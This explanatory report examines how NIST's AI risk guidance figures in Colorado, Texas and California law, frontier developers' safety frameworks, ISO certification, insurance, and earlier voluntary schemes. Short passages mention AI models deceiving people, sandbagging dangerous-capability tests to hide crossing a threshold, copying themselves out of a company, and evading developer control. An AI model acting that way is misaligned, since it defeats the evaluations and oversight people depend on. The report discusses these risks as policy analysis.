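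The defence was also awkwardly drafted. A company could base its programme on either the AI RMF or ISO 42001, but the defence required compliance with both unless the company relied on another framework. It is unclear what complying with the AI RMF means. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that accredited bodies certify organisations against ISO 42001, while NIST's framework has no certification. The attorney general had the power to write rules on the defence, which might have settled these questions.

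Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The 2024 law was due to take effect on 30 June, so no company used its defence. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, also seen in the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI had also sued, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported.

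The new text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST or any framework. Unless xAI's lawsuit delays the law, from 1 January 2027 companies will have to tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, though not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

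Colorado lawmakers had less need for NIST guidance once they dropped the duty of reasonable care. That duty is vague, so companies value a document that shows how to meet it. A duty to send an explanation within 30 days is much clearer, and an official can check compliance without a framework. But ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law also drops annual impact assessments, so it no longer requires companies to look for discrimination before it harms anyone.

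### What the Texas law protects

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, *H.B. No. 149*, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of encouraging suicide or crime. It also may not use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

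It is easy to read the act as protecting any company that follows NIST's guidance, but the wording is narrower. A defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of four routes:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- "an internal review process", if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version of" the Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk

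The NIST condition applies only to internal reviews. A company whose red team finds the violation is protected even if it has never used the profile, but following the profile closely does not protect a company under this clause if it first learns of the violation from the attorney general's letter.

The Texas clause, unlike Colorado's 2024 law, does not require the company to fix what it found. Read literally, it would protect a company that discovered a violation and did not fix it, though a court would probably resist that reading. Companies that fix a violation within the 60 days, and document the fix and any policy changes, cannot be sued for it. The defence should therefore matter mainly when a violation cannot be undone, or when the company and the attorney general disagree about whether the fix was good enough.

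The NIST clause in the Texas act is even less useful to developers of the most capable models. The act separately protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, and a developer whose model helped a user plan an attack would usually also lack the intent that the prohibitions require. The clause therefore gives developers little reason to follow the profile's advice on weapons information, the subject on which that advice matters most.

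### A clinic that points to the profile

An internal review is unlikely to find that a company had bad intentions, but the act also contains a few duties that a company can breach by accident. For example, a health care provider that uses AI in relation to treatment must tell the patient by the first day of treatment, though this deadline does not apply in emergencies.

Suppose a chain of clinics uses a chatbot, built on a licensed language model, to ask patients about their symptoms. Patients who book online see a notice about it. In March the chain starts taking bookings by phone and forgets to give those patients the notice. In June a compliance officer doing a quarterly review finds that 300 patients started treatment without being told about the chatbot. The chain corrects its phone script and writes to all of them. One patient has already complained to the attorney general, who decides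 that the violation cannot be cured because the deadline for telling those patients has passed.

The penalty for an uncurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000, but the act does not explain how to count violations. The clinic would owe at most $200,000 if the whole episode is one violation, and between $24 million and $60 million if each patient counts separately. The defence could therefore save it tens of millions of dollars.

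The Colorado law of 2024 expressly put the burden of proof on the company. The Texas act does not address this, but defendants normally have to prove their own defences, so the clinic probably would too.

| What the clinic must show | Useful records | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| It discovered the violation | The officer's dated report and the correction to the phone script | The clinic started looking only after it heard about the complaint |
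| An internal review process led to the discovery | A written procedure, a schedule and reports from earlier quarters | The "process" was a single search that the clinic described as a review afterwards |
| It substantially complied with the latest profile | A list of the profile's actions, with evidence for those it carried out and reasons for those it skipped | The clinic skipped important actions, or wrote the list for the lawsuit |

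Substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile is hard to judge. In law, the term usually means meeting a text's essential requirements despite minor departures. The profile has no essential requirements because NIST dropped the draft's category of "foundational" actions, which a judge could have used as a starting point.

The clinic would therefore argue that, because it bought its model, it could reasonably skip actions meant for companies that train models as irrelevant. It would focus on the actions closest to the mistake, such as MP-5.1-003, which suggests that companies "consider" telling users about generative AI. The clinic considered this and decided to tell patients, but forgot to do so on the phone. It could truthfully say that it followed the action, even though 300 patients were not told. The attorney general would answer that a company in substantial compliance would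 have noticed the mistake within days, because the profile also has actions on monitoring and recording errors. Either argument could persuade a judge, and the profile does not settle which is right.

The date of the clinic's list would probably matter more than the number of actions on it. A list made in January, with named staff and test results attached, would show that the clinic was using the profile before anything went wrong. The clinic may have to produce similar material anyway. After a complaint through the website, the attorney general can demand descriptions of the system's purpose, data, outputs, known limitations and monitoring, and any metrics used to evaluate it. Companies that follow the profile should already have most of this.

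The Texas act accepts other recognised frameworks, probably including ISO 42001. An ISO 42001 certificate might be better evidence, because an accredited auditor's certificate is easier to present to a judge than a company's account of its own conduct. Dhiman describes certificates that typically last three years, with an audit every year. The Texas clause could lead more companies to adopt ISO 42001 than the NIST document it names.

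If a patient had complained to the clinic first, or a test call had shown that the notice was missing, the clinic could rely on that feedback or testing and would not need to prove anything about NIST.

Courts have had little time to interpret the clause. The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to put the complaint form online, and must wait 60 days after notifying a company before suing.

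### California's duty to describe standards

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), does not mention NIST or any other standards body, although some summaries say it names NIST. It applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

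California requires a description but lets the developer choose the standards. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for lawmakers before the bill passed, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could write that it uses all or part of the AI RMF, or its own method. It is unclear whether a guideline such as the AI RMF is a "national standard", but "best practices" is probably broad enough to cover it.

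The penalty provision is stronger. A large developer that does not comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a NIST recommendation becomes enforceable once the developer promises to follow it. For example, NIST's draft misuse-risk guidelines recommend giving red teams at least as much information as a real attacker would have. A large developer that commits to this in its framework and then gives a red team no information would break California law.

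Developers can avoid this by promising less. A sentence such as "we draw on NIST guidance where appropriate" would be almost impossible to breach. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company in this group. According to the committee, earlier versions of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. An auditor could have checked whether developers used the standards they named.

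SB 53 also covers more than NIST's 2024 documents do. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Those documents contain little guidance on this for developers to incorporate.

Another section of SB 53 could give federal guidance direct legal force, but only for reporting serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are about as strict as the state's own, or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead of the state rules. A developer that does so but fails to meet its standards violates state law, even if the document is otherwise voluntary. The office must withdraw the designation if the document no longer meets the conditions.

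### Whether these clauses are a good idea

Supporters of safe harbours want to give companies certainty and a reason to adopt good practices, neither of which NIST can offer by itself. A small firm that wants to use AI responsibly may not know what a prosecutor would consider enough, and a named framework gives it a specific standard to meet. The state also avoids writing its own technical rules, which is useful in Texas, where the legislature normally meets only every other year. Companies that operate in many states would rather follow one framework than several.

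Legal protection may also encourage companies to look for problems in their own systems. Without it, a company that reviews its systems creates evidence against itself, so its lawyers may prefer that it not look. Colorado's 2024 law and the Texas act both reward companies for finding their own problems, which is probably the best feature of either law. But neither legislature needed to refer to NIST to do this, and Texas protects companies that find problems through testing whether or not they follow a framework.

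The clinic has less certainty than promised because nobody has defined substantial compliance with the profile, so it cannot know in advance whether it complies. The EU goes further for certain official standards and presumes that a product that meets them also meets the legal requirements they cover.

The protection also covers only actions under the AI act. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are using existing consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws against AI companies. Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026) reports that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October 2026 under the state's deceptive trade practices laws. Paxton accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail, and wants a court-appointed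 expert to approve new models. The NIST clause would not protect OpenAI against these claims, however closely the company followed the profile.

Critics can fairly object that safe harbours reward record-keeping. The clinic that kept a complete list of actions but failed to inform 300 patients might escape a penalty, while a clinic that made the same mistake and kept poor records would have to pay one. This may be tolerable for a missing notice, because good records make the mistake easier to find and correct. It would be much harder to accept for a disaster, since a developer that follows NIST's documents still sets its own risk tolerance. No state has yet given a developer immunity for a disaster on the grounds that it followed those documents, and the argument for doing so is weak until the framework contains some limit that a model can fail to meet.

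The other main objection is that the federal government controls the text. Colorado referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, and Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. NIST can therefore change what these provisions require without a vote in either state. If Colorado had kept its 2024 law, companies could eventually have defended themselves against discrimination claims by following a version of the AI RMF without the references to diversity, which the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove. The law required any alternative framework to be about as strict as the statute or stricter, but it did not apply that test to the AI RMF.

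A revision could also make the Texas condition stricter, and companies would have no transition period. The act identifies the profile by its full name, which includes the words "artificial intelligence", but federal documents now use "super intelligence" instead. If NIST published a revised profile under a new name, a court would have to decide whether it was the most recent version of the old one. The court would probably say yes, but a company might contest it.

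A legislature could avoid these problems by naming a dated version, but the law might then fall behind the technology. California's approach to incident reports seems better than either. A state official decides whether a federal document is strict enough and must withdraw approval if it no longer is, so the state gets federal expertise without giving up control. Texas could do the same with the profile by letting a state body approve each new version and say which of the profile's actions matter most.

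These state laws give NIST's guidance a firmer basis than an executive order could, but Congress could still override all of them. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas act in June 2025, he was unsure what federal law would eventually say. In a statement printed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he told state agencies to protect their federal funding if the federal government prohibited states from enforcing AI rules. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

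## What companies did with the documents

A company that relies on the Texas defence may have to show a court what it did with the Generative AI Profile, but other companies can say they follow NIST's guidance without providing evidence. They could mean any of four different uses of a document.

| Use | What the company does | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Mentions the document in a policy or report | The mention itself |
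| Mapping | Matches its own controls to the document's items | A list of controls and item numbers |
| Practising | Carries out the recommendations | Test results, access logs, interviews with staff |
| Deciding | Delays, changes or cancels a release because of a recommendation | A dated record of the decision and the reasons |

Companies commonly cite the NIST documents, including those that develop the most capable models. They also commonly map their own practices to the documents. The evidence that they follow the guidance is mostly indirect. There appears to be no public example of a developer changing a release because of a NIST recommendation, though companies rarely publish their reasons for delaying a model.

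Citing a document and following its practices do not always go together. A company can cite SP 800-218A in every report and still leave its model weights on a shared drive, while a company that has never heard of the document can require two people to approve any export of its weights.

### The frontier developers' frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes it easier to see how they use standards. An article in the National Law Review advises companies to align these frameworks with documents such as the Generative AI Profile or ISO 42001.

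xAI (2025) dated its first framework under the law 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and xAI (2026) issued a longer version in June. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out in May 2026. Google revised the policy it already had, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version.

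| Developer | NIST documents named | Source of its thresholds for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI RMF, as one of several influences | Its own three-tier scales |
| xAI | AI RMF, which it reviews annually, and SP 800-171, for security | Its own criteria, in terms borrowed from the EU's code of practice |
| Google DeepMind | None in the sections on risk and safeguards | Its own "critical capability levels" |
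| Meta | None in the sections on scope and governance | Its own list of catastrophic outcomes |
| Anthropic | None in the announcement | Its own tiers |

OpenAI mentions NIST once in the roughly 20-page document it wrote to explain its compliance with SB 53. It says its approach is "informed by" NIST's AI RMF, ISO 42001 and frontier safety laws, and that it also draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. Developers must explain under SB 53 how they incorporate standards, so OpenAI needed a statement like this whether or not its engineers had read the standards. OpenAI (2026) describes the company's older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

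xAI goes a little further and writes that it integrates the AI RMF and ISO 42001 into its benchmarks and safeguards. It gives no example, and one would be hard to find, because neither document contains a benchmark. Google does name the AI RMF when it writes for another audience. In a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Google links to NIST's page on the framework beside its own safety policy.

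Laws seem to have shaped these texts more than NIST did. OpenAI's framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and those figures match California's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI follows the EU's code of practice when it describes how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

### Thresholds and security levels

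Developers had to settle questions that NIST left open, such as the baseline for judging how much a model helps an attacker. In its misuse-risk guidelines, NIST mentioned both existing models and older tools and let developers choose. OpenAI's middle tier for weapons covers models that give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Google likewise defines its critical levels for misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI.

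These baselines are fixed, but Google also compares a model with current models when deciding whether to release it. If other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Both comparisons are defensible, though the second could let several companies justify their releases by citing each other's models.

Google uses the security levels for model weights that RAND published in 2024. It recommends level 2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, for a model that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. Google also applies the levels to the danger that a model might copy itself out of the company. RAND did not design them for this, but Google considers them the most useful reference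 available.

xAI makes the most specific use of a NIST document. Its security section says the company bases its security standards on SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. NIST first published these requirements in 2015, and they are not about AI. Government contracts can make them compulsory, which presumably gave xAI a reason to choose them. OpenAI relies on ISO's information-security standards instead. Neither company mentions SP 800-218A in its security section, although NIST wrote it for this purpose under the 2023 order.

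### Signs of practice

Some practices that developers report closely match NIST's advice. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them continuously and controls access through approval by more than one person, all of which NIST recommends in PS.1.3. Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models to anticipate its risks, much as the misuse-risk guidelines recommend using proxy models. Meta also usually tests for dangerous abilities before it adds safeguards.

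The match between companies' practices and NIST's recommendations is evidence that the recommendations were sensible, but weak evidence that companies adopted the practices because of NIST. RAND recommends similar protection for model weights, and large technology companies routinely used encryption long before 2024. It would be stronger evidence if a company changed a procedure soon after NIST published a recommendation and cited the item number. Developers' frameworks contain little evidence of this kind.

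The frameworks are also hard to check against actual conduct. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on advanced AI, grades developers on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions. The AI RMF does little to discourage these weaknesses.

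### Who decides on a release

Each company makes the final decision on releasing its models. Google (2026) reports that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. OpenAI does not deploy a model if it considers the remaining risk unacceptable. For the models it does deploy, it documents why it accepts the risk, drawing on advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

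These arrangements fit the AI RMF's recommendations that an organisation assign responsibility and determine its own risk tolerance. They also fit almost any other framework, so they do not show whether a NIST recommendation ever changed a decision. A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found Google's new governance section thin because it does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Without that information, outsiders could not trace any influence NIST's text may have had.

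Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a clear public case of outside pressure on a release. The pressure came from a Commerce Department letter, and as far as is publicly known, the withdrawal order did not involve any NIST document.

### Influence from the companies on NIST

Some of the ideas in NIST's guidance had already appeared in company policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it that September, a month before Biden signed the order. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with a policy in May 2024, two months before NIST released its first draft guidance on misuse risk. METR later counted twelve companies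 with such policies, including Microsoft.

The draft resembles these policies. In January 2025 the institute revised it to match expected abilities to safeguards instead of setting thresholds for each threat, which brought it even closer to Anthropic's method. Anthropic would presumably welcome this, since it describes its policy as a model for industry-wide safety standards. The companies could have passed on their ideas through channels such as NIST's consortium, the comment periods and the testing agreements. But GovAI recommended the same change, and many people working on this subject know each other, so it is unclear exactly how the ideas reached the institute.

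NIST had few specialists and was right to learn from the companies that had tried these methods, but guidance based on current practice seldom goes beyond what leading companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the frontier AI laws that passed also mirror industry practice. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, defends this approach by arguing that once the law requires a practice, a company cannot quietly abandon it when competition increases. That argument does not apply to NIST's guidelines, which are voluntary.

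### The Berkeley profile

Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley tried to make the AI RMF specific enough for frontier developers. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's four functions and numbering and gives guidance for companies that train large models. Version 1.0 was published in 2023. Version 1.1, from January 2025, adds actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile.

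Unlike NIST, the researchers name a minimum. They list nine high-priority steps, covering 11 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, and describe them as the least that users of the profile should do:

- Review all the other steps before each major decision to continue developing or to release a model (Manage 1.1).
- Take on the tasks for which the company has better information or abilities than others in the supply chain (Govern 2.1).
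- Set risk thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks (Map 1.5).
- Identify foreseeable uses and misuses, including help with weapons (Map 1.1).
- Ask whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
- Use red teams to look for dangerous abilities (Measure 1.1).
- Keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
- Apply controls such as independent audits, gradual increases in scale and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
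- Report the risks to people inside and outside the company (Govern 4.2).

SIIA, the software trade group, complained that buyers cannot document the training data of someone else's model. The Berkeley rule on dividing tasks would address this by assigning that job to the developer.

Barrett and colleagues support the rule on thresholds with a passage from the AI RMF. NIST wrote in 2023 that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risks. The framework does not specify how a company would recognise a catastrophic risk. Setting a threshold in advance, as Barrett and colleagues propose, makes the instruction to stop easier to apply.

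The profile also covers loss of control over AI systems, which NIST left out of its 2024 documents. Version 1.1 expanded the guidance on models that deceive people, understand their own situation, or deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). A threshold does not help if a model can use sandbagging to hide that it has crossed it.

The researchers tested the guidance on existing models and published the results separately. Such a test can show whether the instructions are clear enough for an outsider to apply, but not whether they would have changed what a developer did, since the models were already finished.

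A developer that adopts the profile still chooses its own thresholds, and a university has even less power than NIST to object to its choices. The profile does not seem to have become a common reference, since neither OpenAI nor xAI names it when listing the standards that influenced them. The profile may be more useful to people who assess developers, because it gives them a short list of things to ask for.

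### What surveys of other companies can show

Companies can use the AI RMF without registering or passing an audit, so only surveys could show how many do. Dhiman calls the framework widely adopted, which is plausible, but no good survey seems to have measured its adoption.

Recent surveys ask about AI governance more generally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing AI agents. Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect between these results. They may be right, but the surveys asked different groups about different things, and a company could manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature plan for agents. Neither result shows whether companies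 used NIST's documents.

The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm. The firm benefits from the finding that more than 90% of business leaders want insurance tailored to frontier AI, whether or not the finding is accurate.

Asking companies whether they use the AI RMF would not show how they use it. A manager could truthfully say that her company "uses the NIST framework" whether it mentions the framework in a policy, matches it to other standards, or tests every system against it. A better question would be whether and when the company has rejected or withdrawn a system after such a test.

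### Mapping the AI RMF to ISO 42001

Companies often match the AI RMF to ISO 42001, the management standard for AI, using a crosswalk, a table that pairs items in one document with items in another. NIST has published some crosswalks of its own. ISO 42001 has 38 controls under nine objectives. With a good crosswalk, a company can run one set of controls and reuse its evidence for both documents.

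The health insurer might apply GV-1.3-002 by requiring its coverage chatbot to answer 98 of 100 test questions correctly before launch. It would keep the written threshold, the test results and the minutes of the launch meeting, which would also help an ISO auditor check whether the insurer plans its work and evaluates performance. The auditor could object if the insurer launched after a score of 90 without recording a reason, but would have less ground to object if the insurer had set the threshold at 80 and documented why. The mapping makes it easier to check that the insurer follows its own rules, but it does not make those rules stricter.

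Dhiman argues that many mappings are incomplete and sometimes misleading because the documents cover different things. ISO 42001 covers an organisation's management system, and the AI RMF covers how an organisation handles risk throughout an AI system's life. The EU's AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies responsible for them. A table comparing the three can give the impression that a certificate satisfies the law.

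The documents also define risk differently. The AI Act treats certain credit-scoring systems as high-risk because that use is on a list. A lender following the AI RMF would assess its own system in context and might conclude that the risk was low. Even if that was correct under the AI RMF, the lender would still have every duty that the AI Act sets for listed uses. Dhiman proposes a structure that keeps the two risk classifications separate but uses the same evidence for both, with worked examples for credit scoring and medical decisions. It seems sensible, but nobody has yet tested it in long-term studies of companies. He also warns that all three documents are falling behind general-purpose models and AI agents.

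### Certificates

Companies can pass or fail an ISO 42001 audit, but no body certifies compliance with NIST's AI RMF. Anthropic holds an ISO 42001 certificate from Schellman, an audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The certificate covers matters such as clear responsibilities, oversight and information for users, which overlap heavily with the AI RMF's Govern function.

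Certification is stronger evidence of what a company does than a statement in its policy, because an outsider has looked at the records. But the auditor examines how the company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. Dhiman notes that ISO 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts and law. A developer could therefore keep its certificate after releasing a model that outside experts considered too dangerous, if it had followed its own procedures.

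Security audits come closer to testing results. OpenAI has an ISO 27001 certificate for information security and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These audits could reveal, for instance, that former employees still had access to a system, but they would not show a customer whether the controls could stop a foreign intelligence service.

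### Insurance

Insurers could turn NIST's advice into requirements that affect what customers pay. Trout and colleagues want insurers to consider which standards a customer has passed an audit for, and perhaps to deny cover to customers who have passed none. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. They want a similar body to write prescriptive standards for AI agents, and accredited auditors to check compliance.

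They also want insurers to use test scores to set prices. Insurers normally rely on records of past losses, but Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Loss records therefore go out of date quickly, and a test of the current system would be more informative.

Suppose the Texas clinic chain wants liability cover for the chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms. NIST suggests in MS-2.5-003 that companies verify the sources a system cites. An underwriter could choose 1,000 patient questions, run them through the chatbot and count the answers that cite a medical guideline that does not exist. The clinic would pay the normal premium if there were fewer than five such answers and double if there were five to 20, and it would get no cover if there were more. These figures are invented, but the insurer would be adding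 two things to NIST's suggestion, a test set the clinic did not choose and a higher premium or loss of cover for poor results.

So far, insurers' use of the Generative AI Profile is mostly a proposal. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies that do not mention AI, and insurers have not priced it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, and policies that expressly cover them are new and inconsistent. An insurer has no reason to ask about the Profile if it has not noticed the risk or has excluded it.

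The scheme would also work less well for the largest developers than for the clinic. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues consider losses from failures at these suppliers uninsurable and advise insurers to exclude them for now. For catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon or a loss of control over AI, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers it covers, special bonds that pay out after a disaster, and government backing. Until these exist, insurers can price the risk of the clinic's mistakes but have little means of charging a frontier developer more for a dangerous model.

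## What earlier voluntary schemes showed

NIST's AI documents are too new, and companies' use of them too poorly recorded, to show how well this kind of guidance works, but three earlier schemes have longer records. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 and made it voluntary for companies. SP 800-171, the NIST security requirements that xAI uses, became a condition of defence contracts. In July 2023, three months before Biden signed his order, seven AI companies made safety pledges to the White House.

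### The case for soft law

Soft law means norms that guide conduct without direct legal enforcement, such as standards, codes of conduct and certificates. The argument for relying on it has four premises:

1. An agency can publish guidance faster than a legislature can pass a law.
2. The agency can revise the guidance as the technology changes.
3. Specialists write it, so it is more likely to be technically sound.
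4. Companies follow it because they want a good reputation, government contracts or protection from lawsuits.

If all four hold, guidance should improve companies' conduct sooner than a law would, and with fewer mistakes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can try different methods, use the same one in countries with different legal systems, and aim at something other than minimising legal risk. The last advantage deserves more attention than it usually gets, because engineers who follow guidance can look for what works, while a company under a legal duty tends to ask its lawyers what is enough to comply.

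NIST can publish voluntary guidance quickly. President Barack Obama ordered the Cybersecurity Framework in early 2013, and NIST published it a year later. But many other bodies can publish quickly too, and their standards and frameworks accumulate. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. It says that companies do not know which of the many rules and frameworks to follow, or which firms to hire to check their compliance.

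Guidance is harder to update once a government agency enforces it. NIST updated the Cybersecurity Framework in 2018 and 2024, and companies could move to the new version whenever they liked. NIST also published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but more than two years later the Defense Department was still enforcing the second. The department had good reason to keep the second revision, since contractors had spent years preparing for it, but its contracts didn't benefit from the update.

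Voluntary guidance can be hard to adopt without expertise, because specialists sometimes write it for other specialists. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined why some organisations had not adopted the Cybersecurity Framework. Its report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, lists a lack of necessary knowledge and skills among the obstacles, along with competing priorities and conflicts with other requirements.

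The fourth premise matters most, because even excellent guidance changes nothing if nobody follows it. Wang and colleagues describe several ways this premise can fail. A company may stay out of a scheme, join and do nothing, carry out only part of the guidance, or act in ways nobody can verify, while the public may believe the company has changed. Even a willing company may be unable to follow the guidance if its suppliers need to change too, like the insurer that cannot document the training data of a model it licensed.

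### Who measured the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework sorted the work of protecting computer systems into five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A company using it compares its current practices with the state it wants to reach, then plans how to close the gap. NIST did not set a minimum level that companies had to meet. It used much the same design for its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in 2023.

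The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as water, energy and health care, and in this period nine federal agencies shared the lead role in protecting them. In 2018 GAO found that none of the nine had measured how far companies in its sectors used the framework, and recommended that they start. Two years later only two had methods for doing so, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020).

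GAO interviewed 12 organisations in 2020, and all of them used NIST's cybersecurity framework fully or partly. MeriTalk's *Critical Infrastructure Agencies Must Fully Adopt NIST Cyber Framework, GAO Says* reports that the benefits varied and included identifying risks and adopting common standards. Twelve organisations that agreed to be interviewed probably do not represent whole industries.

By February 2022, eight years after NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework, agencies had measured adoption in three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and identified improvements in two. Insurance Journal's *Most Critical Infrastructure Sectors Haven’t Adopted NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2022) reports these findings, but its headline overstates them, because the agencies responsible for the other 13 sectors did not know whether companies there used the framework widely or hardly at all.

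The agencies had some excuse, because they could not demand information from infrastructure operators and had to rely on surveys and on what industry groups chose to share, according to Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022). Health officials told GAO that the pandemic and a rise in ransomware attacks had taken their attention. As a result, the government could not tell whether its main cybersecurity advice was working.

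The water sector provides the best evidence of an effect. GAO reported that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a 32% increase in the use of recommended security controls at 146 water utilities. This is encouraging because EPA measured the utilities' practices rather than their awareness of the framework. But those utilities are a small share of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, and utilities that let an agency look at their security are probably more careful than most. Without a comparison group, EPA also could not separate the framework's effect from the effect of growing fear of ransomware.

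### SP 800-171 on the contractor's word

Defence contractors had less choice. SP 800-171 covers companies that hold sensitive government information. Its second revision has 110 requirements, and it is clear whether a contractor meets many of them, such as the requirement that staff prove their identity with something besides a password when they log in remotely.

The Defense Department wrote these requirements into its contracts and gave companies until the end of 2017 to meet them. Faveri and colleagues call this kind of influence the "power of the purse". The department did this without a new law, but it let each contractor judge its own compliance.

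In 2019, at the Defense Secretary's request, the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) checked how reliable those judgements were. It chose 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and assessed the security controls at nine of those 26. Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019) lists the common failings, including weak passwords, slow handling of known vulnerabilities, poor control of removable media such as USB drives, and missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity).

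The nine companies were not chosen at random, so their results cannot show how many contractors had these problems. But the failings were basic, and all nine companies had accepted contracts that prohibited them. Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported that the military services and defence agencies had no process to verify contractors' security.

Contractors continued to implement the requirements inconsistently, and DoD OIG issued five audit reports on the problem between 2018 and 2023. From late 2020, the department made companies report a score when they bid for new contracts. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met. Officials could compare the scores, but most companies calculated their own. DoD OIG also warned in 2022 that the rule left out existing contracts, so weaknesses there could remain undetected.

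### The attempt to add outside assessors

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check many contractors against SP 800-171. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, officials introduced the program in 2020, cut it from five levels to three in 2021 and allowed more companies to assess themselves, then spent several years writing the regulations.

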